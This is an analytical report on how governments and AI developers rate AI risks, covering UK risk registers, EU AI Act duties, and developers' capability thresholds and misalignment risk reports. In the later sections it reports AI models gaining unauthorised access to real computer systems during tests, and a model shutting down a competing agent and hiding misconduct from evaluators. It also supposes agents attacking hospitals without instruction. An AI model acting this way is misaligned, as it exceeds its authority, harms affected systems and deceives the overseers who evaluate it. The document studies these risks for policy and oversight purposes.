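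Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adding the same remote-work measure to their data narrows the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 18 points to 15. The two teams also measure different outcomes. The junior share of a firm's new hires can fall without any drop in the number of juniors hired, if the firm hires more senior staff.

The best test is in jobs where the explanations make different predictions, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, which are highly exposed to AI but rarely done from home. If remote work were the whole explanation, young people in these jobs should be doing no worse than those in other jobs that cannot be done remotely, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that they are doing worse. This is probably the strongest evidence that AI is a cause, though other software was already replacing some clerical work before chatbots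 arrived.

### Unemployment, AI spending and Europe

Graduate unemployment figures give the claim less support. The rate for young US graduates rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the increase since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. That would leave about 0.2 percentage points for everything else, including AI.

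These averages stop in 2025, but AI may not have been common enough at work to affect graduates until 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, therefore examined June, July and August of that year. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

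This is compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a café is not counted as unemployed. Still, the finding limits how severe the harm can be, since most people who were turned away from exposed occupations seem to have found other work, stayed in education or stopped looking.

Firms that spend heavily on AI have not cut their junior staff either. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes research on more than 21,000 US firms by the financial company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. The research found that entry-level staff at the biggest AI spenders grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This does not show that AI created the jobs, because a thriving firm can afford both new software and new recruits.

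The newest figures are European, and they conflict. On 9 November 2026, the ifo Institute reported that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in exposed German occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. (The US figure to compare with this is the 11% fall, not the 19% gap.) The institute does not claim that AI caused the fall, and mentions demographic change and longer training as other possible explanations. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the EU. By its figures, as Infobae reports them, the rate at which people aged 15 to 29 started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, a drop of 11%. For people aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a drop of 13%. But Eurofound's younger group covers a much wider age range than ifo's, so its figures could miss a setback for people in their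 early twenties.

### The row before and after

The narrowed claim is "Undetermined" in the status vocabulary set out earlier. AI can do some of the work and employers are using it, so the harm is at least possible, but nobody has convincingly traced the gap to AI.

| Column | Specimen | Rebuilt row | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Economic displacement | AI has reduced young people's employment in exposed occupations, mainly through less hiring | – |
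| Population | No column | US workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations | – |
| Status | "Beginning" | Undetermined | To Occurring: young people's employment falls further at firms that adopt AI than at similar firms with the same remote-work policy. To Possible: nationwide records show no gap after adjusting for remote work |
| Evidence | "15% of customer service roles automated" | Employment 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed peers (Brynjolfsson and colleagues); no spike in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 (Fairlie and Wu) | A correction to either result |
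| Strength of evidence | No column | High that the gap exists at the firms studied; low that AI caused it | Up for AI as a cause: nationwide records show the gap in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. Down: they show none there |
| Impact | "200M+ jobs at risk" | Employment 0% to 19% lower because of AI; number of people not estimated | A study that isolates AI's effect would narrow the range |
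| Trend | One undefined upward word | Gap widening: 15% in July 2025, 19% in June 2026. Trend in AI's own effect unknown | To "steady": the gap is still 18% to 20% in June 2027. To "narrowing": it is below 18% |
| Main rival explanation | No column | Remote work, which makes beginners harder to train (Lambert and Schindler) | Weaker if the gap keeps widening while remote work does not spread |
| Last review | No column | November 2026; next due May 2027 | Earlier if the gap moves by 3 points |

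The range in the impact cell runs from no effect, if other causes explain the whole gap, to the full gap, if AI caused all of it. It is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out the possibility that AI has helped young workers, which the evidence does not exclude. The trend rests on two dates, but both figures come from the same measure. It should be easy to keep current, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still updates the series on its *Canaries dashboard*.

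The last column makes the row informative, as defined at the start of this section, because it commits the author to revising the row if particular findings appear. Readers can then check whether the author did.

The specimen's row has 14 words, and the rebuilt one is more than ten times as long. A busy official could no longer read a table of 13 such rows in a minute. The rebuilt row also covers much less. It leaves out freelancers, for example, although Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also contains no forecast, whereas "200M+ jobs at risk" at least alerted readers that much larger losses were possible later. Each of these would need its own row, and the forecast would need a probability and a date.

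If there is room for only one line, an author could write: "Undetermined. Young people's employment in AI-exposed US jobs was 19% behind their peers' in June 2026, but remote work may be the cause." This version omits the doubts about education and ADP's customers, so it should link to the full row.

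## How governments use AI risk ratings

Even a careful row, like the one on young workers' employment, is useful to a government only if someone there has to read it and decide what to do. The United Kingdom is a good place to study such decisions because it has published a register of national risks since 2008 and a public inquiry has examined how one of its ratings went wrong.

### From a classified assessment to local plans

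The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk has an owner, usually the government department that deals with the subject. The owner describes a reasonable worst-case scenario and rates its likelihood and impact. Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then challenge the assessment, which the government sees as a protection against groupthink. The Cabinet Office runs the process and publishes what is not too sensitive.

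Officials also decide which risks to rate. An internal document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how they did this in an older version of the process. They set a risk aside as "under review" if it would not challenge central government, if its scenario had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years, or if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk. They did the same if the description was too specific to assess or there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it".

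Under these rules, a risk could be missing from the register because it was small, improbable, similar to another or unknown, and readers could not tell which. The document also gives the probability limit as 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. The percent sign is presumably an error, and the intended limit was the decimal fraction 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. An assessor who used the percentage would have kept risks down to a probability a hundred times lower than one who used the fraction.

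Planners use the ratings mainly to set priorities. England has 38 local resilience forums, in which emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together, and each forum produces a register for its area. London's partnership works out what the national risks mean for the city and focuses on the higher-rated ones. Boroughs then adapt the London register, according to Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*. Definitions can go out of date as registers are adapted locally. Hillingdon's document describes the 2025 national edition as covering the next two years, but since 2023 the government has assessed non-malicious risks over five years.

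A risk without a rating has no obvious place in this system. The government's 2026 guide gives examples of local priorities across England. A few areas mention cyber security or reliance on technology, but none mentions AI.

### The 2017 estimate of up to 100 deaths

The register's best-known failure is in its 2017 edition, which had separate entries for emerging infectious diseases, such as SARS and Ebola, and for pandemic influenza. The government expected an emerging disease, at worst, to cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100. It expected pandemic influenza to cause symptoms in up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. Covid-19 was an emerging disease, but its effects were on the scale expected of pandemic influenza. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 2,000 times the maximum given for emerging diseases.

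The government had put a disaster of roughly the right size in the highest impact level, but for a different virus. People sometimes wrongly quote the 100 deaths as if it had thought no pandemic could be worse. Officials had apparently assumed that a new disease other than flu would stay as small as recent ones had been in Britain. They had only a few past outbreaks as evidence, and readers could not tell from the figure how weak that evidence was.

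In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the secrecy of the process, its short time horizon and its neglect of unlikely but severe risks. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic flu, and had planned more for coping with the effects of an outbreak than for preventing its spread. The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios and consider how several risks could combine.

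By then the government had changed parts of the process. The Cabinet Office (2023) describes the review before the 2023 edition as the most substantial since the assessment began. The Royal Academy of Engineering challenged the method, and officials took the Lords inquiry into account. Officials also extended the assessment period for non-malicious risks to five years. BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports in *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) that in 2025 they began to update risks whenever they had better evidence.

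The 2026 edition of the register prioritises planning for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, so the pandemic rating doesn't depend on guessing which virus will come next. The register still relies on reasonable worst-case scenarios, but it now includes several versions of the scenario for some risks.

Anyone who writes a worst case for AI could repeat the 2017 mistake of treating the damage from a past event as an upper limit. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, but the next attack could do more, just as Covid-19 did more than SARS.

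### Why the government treats AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes that edition as describing AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", but the government classed AI as a chronic risk. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) noted that the register lacked a detailed assessment of the threat. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP and later the minister who presented the 2026 edition to Parliament, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it.

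The government defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-limited event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, whereas a chronic risk does its damage gradually. The 2023 review removed assessments of chronic risks from the register to make it more usable for emergency responders. This is a reasonable aim, since they can rehearse for a flood but not for a slow change in the labour market. However, the government then published no dedicated assessment of chronic risks for almost two years.

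The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Officials reviewed the literature on each risk and had experts inside and outside government challenge their conclusions. They also held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect each other. They did not rate likelihood or impact because they consider traditional probabilistic assessment "less effective" for systemic, long-lasting risks.

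It is hard to assign a probability to the AI entry, "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", because it describes a subject rather than an event. The difficulty comes more from the entry's breadth than from the slowness of the harm. The IPCC attaches likelihoods to many findings about gradual climate change because it first breaks the subject into specific claims. Officials could do the same for AI by choosing quantities such as annual losses to cloned-voice fraud or the employment gap among young workers.

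### What the AI entry rates

The four-page AI entry covers topics including biased decisions, poisoned training data, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, tax revenue and energy use. It links AI to seven other risks, two of them acute: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table compares the entry's contents with what a register would rate.

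| Column in a register | What the AI entry contains |
|---|---|
| Status | No rating; mostly statements of what AI can or could do |
| Evidence | A section headed "Current evidence", with references but no judgement of their strength |
| Likelihood | None |
| Impact | No level, and no estimate of people affected or money lost |
| Trend | One measured trend, in computing power; otherwise possible futures described in words |

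The measured trend is that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently" doubling every three to four months, which would mean growth by a factor of 8 to 16 a year. This figure comes from a 2023 government review, so "currently" was at least two years out of date when the entry was published. Computing power is also something developers put into their models, so it is an even less direct measure of harm than METR's time horizons.

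The entry uses "could", "may" or "might" for most of the risks, and uses "likely" only once, in a sentence about huge gains in productivity. A reader could therefore think that the government is more confident of the benefits than of the harms. That may well be true, but officials rated neither, so the difference in wording could also be an accident of drafting.

The entry does serve its stated purpose of helping organisations think about the future. A business can use the analysis to pick several chronic risks, imagine how they might combine, and plan for the result. One of its examples combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of security staff. A team can have that discussion without a score, as it can with a risk matrix.

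The missing ratings matter more to a minister who has to choose between spending on AI risks and spending on antimicrobial resistance. They will also matter when the government publishes the next edition, which it plans to do before the end of this Parliament. Readers will have to compare what the two editions say could happen to judge whether the government thinks the risk from AI has grown.

### Loss of control and the AI risk register

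The AI entry does not mention loss of control. In February 2026, an MP or peer asked the government whether it would include loss-of-control scenarios in the next National Risk Register. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He said that officials keep all the register's risks under review and had dealt with the challenges of AI as a chronic risk and in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios.

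According to the House of Lords Library, the department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, which works with the government's AI Security Institute to reduce AI risks. The department has apparently not published its AI register, so outsiders can't judge how good it is. They don't know what its scenarios are, how officials rated them, who owns them or when anyone last reviewed them. Jarvis's answer establishes only that the register has an entry for loss of control.

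Another question was about which mechanisms coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. The minister for AI replied by describing the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Such research may make an emergency less likely, but it would not establish who should contact whom during one.

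The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Its new entries include cyber attacks on data infrastructure and police systems, and interference in the democratic process. A Cabinet Office press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, links the new cyber risks to the spread of more sophisticated AI. Loss of control was not added, and the register still classes AI as a chronic risk.

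The owners of acute risks must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make theirs worse. For example, the owner of a cyber risk might argue that AI lets less skilled criminals attack a water company. This is an improvement because AI can now raise a rating that planners use, but it doesn't help with emergencies that have no entry of their own in the register.

### The case for acute AI risks

The register classes climate change as a chronic risk but gives heatwaves and floods their own acute entries, with scenarios and ratings. It could do the same for AI, keeping it as a chronic risk while adding entries for particular AI emergencies. One entry might cover a group of AI agents that, without being told to, breaks into several hospitals' computer systems at once and keeps going for a week.

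An attack by an AI model that no person intended would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, but it would fit poorly into the current register, because malicious and other risks have different assessment periods and such an attack is not clearly either kind. The response could also differ, since there would be no criminals to arrest or foreign government to deter, and the quickest remedy might be for a company in California to switch off its model. To write a scenario for such an attack, officials would have to work out in advance whom they would call and what they could demand.

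RAND, a research organisation that the government commissioned to study the problem, made similar recommendations in July 2025. They include a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it and clear procedures for raising the alarm.

The government's best reply is that it prepares for consequences whatever their cause. A hospital without working computers needs the same paper records and spare staff whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a machine. Adding a row for every cause would also make the register longer without making anyone safer. This argument is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for the people who have to stop the attack.

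The other difficulty is that experts disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a serious risk. The House of Lords Library notes that this uncertainty makes it hard for policymakers to reduce the risk. Under the older selection rules, officials could have set the risk aside for lack of evidence, although the government has not given that as its reason.

The incidents of summer 2026 weaken this objection for agents that exceed their authority, even if it may still hold for a permanent loss of human control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, describes incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself. He stresses that all of them began in testing or development, and existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. But he also says that the organisations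 affected had met the cyber security standards where they operated. The failures in good practice were therefore mostly by the people running the agents, and a hospital can't control what those people do.

The government already accepts part of the case, as the same statement commits £115 million to two programmes. One is on AI and biosecurity, and the other is to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. A response team needs scenarios to train on, and if officials have to write them anyway, they could publish a rated version of at least one.

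### A rating with legal duties in the European Union

UK ratings of AI models do not oblige developers to do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The first of the ten gaps it identifies is the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept and a new regulator to enforce the limits.

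The European Union's AI Act has a legal category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. If the classification stands, the developer must test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

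The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. They agree not to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk until they have reduced that risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the law.

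The EU therefore uses two different ratings, the computing power used to train a model and the company's later judgement of whether the model's risk is acceptable. Computing power is on a ratio scale and anyone with the training records can check it, so it is a practical trigger for a legal duty. But it is a crude guide to danger, since a smaller model trained on the right data might be better at designing a virus. The later judgement is much closer to what people want to know, but the company makes it about its own product. The law sets a deadline and requires a written record that a regulator can ask to see. These rules make it harder for the company to avoid the judgement, but they don't ensure that it is accurate.

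When a rating triggers legal duties, companies also have a reason to influence it. A developer whose model is just over the EU's threshold could save a lot of money by showing that the model belongs below it, whereas a developer gains nothing by disputing its place in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

### Whether ratings have changed decisions

The clearest evidence that a British rating matched real plans comes from the pandemic. Flu had been at or near the top of the register for years, and the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for flu. But the rating may not have caused the plan, because officials who already believed that flu was the main danger could have produced both.

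Decisions can also change ratings. The government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the 2026 register because the UK had reduced its reliance on Russian gas. The removal resulted from an energy policy, and anyone who looked only at the dates might get cause and effect backwards.

There is no public evidence that an AI rating in any British register has changed a decision. Narayan's statement on the £115 million refers to the summer's incidents and to the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every five months, but mentions neither register. In late 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He too relied on the institute's research, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

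Ministers may have seen ratings that the public has not. The Treasury could have agreed to pay for the new programmes because of ratings in the classified assessment or the department's AI register, and a statement to Parliament would not necessarily mention this. Ratings may also have small effects that nobody records, such as a council choosing a cyber exercise over a flood exercise.

The government could test whether its risk ratings affect spending. It raised the impact rating for a water supply failure to the top level in 2026, so researchers could compare what water companies and local forums spend on emergency supplies before and after the change. For AI risks, a department that approves new spending could record which rating it relied on and whether it would have decided differently if the rating had been one level lower.

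## How AI developers use risk ratings

A government usually decides how to respond to a rating after seeing it. Several AI developers have settled part of their response beforehand by promising to add certain safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if it turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk register built around such promises.

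### A register that includes the response

In this register, each risk has an owner and two risk levels, one before safeguards and one after, both for the company's riskiest model. The register also gives key risk indicators, which are proxy measurements of the risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. For each indicator level, it lists the controls required and the risk that should remain once they are in place. An action plan sets out deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

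The entry linking indicators to controls is the main improvement over an ordinary register. With the British government's toolkit, for example, a team that scores a risk at 12 still has to work out what to do about it.

Campos and colleagues illustrate the link with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must maintain "security level 3", on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (They write "below $500M", but must mean damage above that amount.)

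Some invented probabilities show how a company could use a model's score to choose a control. Suppose criminals have a 10% chance of stealing the model in a given year, and a 20% chance of causing $500 million in damage once they have it. The risk is 2% a year, twice the 1% limit. If security level 3 cuts the chance of theft to 4%, the risk falls to 0.8% and the company may continue. An update then raises the model's score to 80% and the chance of damage to 40%. The risk is now 1.6%, so level 3 is no longer enough, and the company has to cut the chance of theft to 2.5%. If it can't, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development.

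A real row would need more than one control, because protecting a model from theft does not stop a paying customer from misusing it. Campos and colleagues suggest separate indicators for misuse, such as how often users bypass the safeguards. They also concede that current methods cannot reliably establish numerical links like the one in their example.

If ten developers each kept to the 1% limit, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year could still be almost 10%, assuming the risks were independent. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, and think regulators should set it. The US aviation regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, but no regulator has set an equivalent for AI.

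### Capability thresholds as status ratings

Developers' capability thresholds resemble the Cybench score more than the 1% limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, observes that companies use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside factors such as who might attack and how.

A threshold rating is a status rating that covers only capability, so a model would get the same rating whether it was kept in a locked laboratory or sold to the public.

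Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some will not release a model, or will stop developing it, once it passes a threshold, while others add stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice requires. If a model needs a safeguard once it scores 60% on a test, the company should probably add it at 50%, because users may get better performance from the model than its testers did.

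### Reached, treated as reached, and not ruled out

OpenAI rated the hacking abilities of its models in three ways during 2026. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution, according to the model's system card (the document about tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model). On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

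| Wording | What the company claims | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model has the ability | Whether anyone could use it to do harm |
| Treated as reached | The company will apply that level's safeguards | Whether the model has the ability |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence does not exclude the ability | How probable it is, since 3% and 90% both fit |

OpenAI made all three judgements about its own models. When it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI still began a release two days after the final rating, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities.

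A precautionary rating is a decision about what to do, so it depends on costs as well as evidence. Suppose extra safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion in damage if a model has a dangerous ability. They are worth having if the chance that it does is above 1%. A company that puts the chance at 5% should therefore treat the model as having reached the threshold for that ability, even though it thinks the model probably hasn't. If the safeguards cost $200 million, the chance would have to be above 10%, so the company should not treat the threshold as reached.

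Copying a precautionary "High" into a column about what models can do would record a finding that nobody had made. OpenAI's ratings from February and September are also not a reliable measure of how fast hacking ability grew, because GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached the High level. "Cannot rule out" is even harder to interpret without details of the tests, since a company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same.

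Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers models that speed up the company's own progress by a set amount, and much can depend on the wording. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic said it believed that its internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When METR refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more.

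Anthropic was below the threshold on METR's central estimate, but could not rule out being above it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should therefore have treated the threshold as reached. His argument is slightly weaker because METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

The day after the release, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met this threshold after all. Its policy applies the threshold when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, so a register that marked this threshold "reached" would be recording a forecast.

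### Anthropic's chemical and biological ratings

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for models that help people develop new chemical or biological weapons. The model's card describes an exercise in which people used it on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so.

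However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have changed it. Without an answer, readers cannot tell how informative the "not reached" rating is. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would count as reaching the threshold, anyone could have checked the rating against the result.

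A developer may still restrict a model that falls below the threshold. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic also changed the threshold in August 2026. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. A model that helped a team of experts work five times faster without replacing any of them could have met the old definition but not the new one. A "not reached" rating therefore means something different before and after the change.

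In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic's August report included a section on changes to its policy, so readers could at least see that the policy had changed.

### From "very low" to "low"

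Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk that such behaviour would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words.

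The risk then rose without a change in the main rating. Anthropic assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4.8 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.8*). In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A register that recorded only "very low" would have shown no change since the previous autumn.

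Such qualifications also get lost in retelling. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) shortened the February rating to "low, but not negligible". This seemed harmless at the time, but by August "low" was a different rating.

Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026, after the Opus 5 system card in July and before the Opus 5.5 system card in September. The change could reflect more dangerous models, new evidence or a different rating scale.

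More capable models may be part of the reason Anthropic raised its risk assessment for internal system tampering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 assessed the model by comparing it with Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated "very low". The August report also covered an unreleased system called Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview.

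Anthropic probably raised its frontier AI risk rating by one level mainly because of new evidence. SC Media reports that Anthropic cited recent security incidents involving its models. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, focuses more on controlled experiments in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent and hid some of its misconduct from evaluators.

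Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards. The incidents showed that these tendencies could affect computers outside a test.

The dates also suggest that the difference in ratings comes from the evidence. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, and the Opus 5 card, which gave the "very low" rating, came out on 24 July. The higher rating therefore applies to an earlier period than the lower one, so an increase in danger after July cannot explain it. If the August judgement is right, the July rating was probably too low.

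The scale may have changed too. Anthropic called this category "Sabotage" in its February *Risk Report* (2026) and renamed it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. The new name could cover more kinds of behaviour, since a model can do serious damage while pursuing a task too single-mindedly, without trying to sabotage anything.

Verbal ratings can be read in very different ways. In the August report, Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who took these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 0.3%. Another who took them to mean 10% and 55% would get 4.5%, fifteen times as much, though both might describe the result as "low". Both calculations assume that the misaligned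 model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it.

Anthropic also rates each model against an earlier one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against a shifting baseline, the total can rise unnoticed. If each of eight releases added 10% to the risk, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would more than double it. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the Mythos 5.2 card, in which Anthropic accepts that the model's stronger covert abilities weaken parts of its earlier argument but keeps the conclusion.

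### The case for and against self-rating

Developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily discover. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended only for staff kept Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons switched off on the platforms where the company collected feedback from contractors. The setting also switched off logging. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, about 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations with the models on these platforms.

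After finding the fault, Anthropic had a Claude model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. Nobody outside the company could have done this search. An evaluator who tested only the public product would have found the filters working.

But Anthropic's February risk report, published while the fault was still there, did not include these platforms as a source of risk. Although Anthropic had access to the facts, its first rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon was wrong. It later raised that rating retroactively, as a security blog explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

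A company has an interest in the result of its own risk ratings, as it does with the EU's legal threshold. Campos and colleagues recommend that managers who make decisions about a risk should not also advise on it, and that internal auditors should report to the board. Stelling and colleagues found few commitments of this kind among twelve companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

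These scores cover published commitments, and companies may do more in private. Stelling and colleagues used the framework by Campos and colleagues as their benchmark, and the two papers share several authors, so the low scores partly show that companies had not adopted one group's preferred methods. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was in things that at least one competitor had already promised to do.

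A system card gives the company's position, and readers cannot see how many of the staff who worked on it would have chosen different ratings. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz reports that David Robinson, the lead writer of the Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. His resignation does not show that any rating in the card was wrong.

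### What outside reviewers can check

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, working only from the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but says it changed none of its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

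A reviewer in this position can check whether the conclusion follows from the facts in the report, but not whether important facts are missing. Someone who reviewed the February report on the same terms could not have learned about the broken filters. Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says this depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

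Outsiders can also test the models themselves, although the choice of test affects the results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can change when evaluators switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that testers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access. Companies hesitate to give that access because it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model.

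When METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's research. But some of the evidence METR published came from Anthropic, including the claim that the model solved most of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. A register that cited both METR and Anthropic for the task result would count one source twice.

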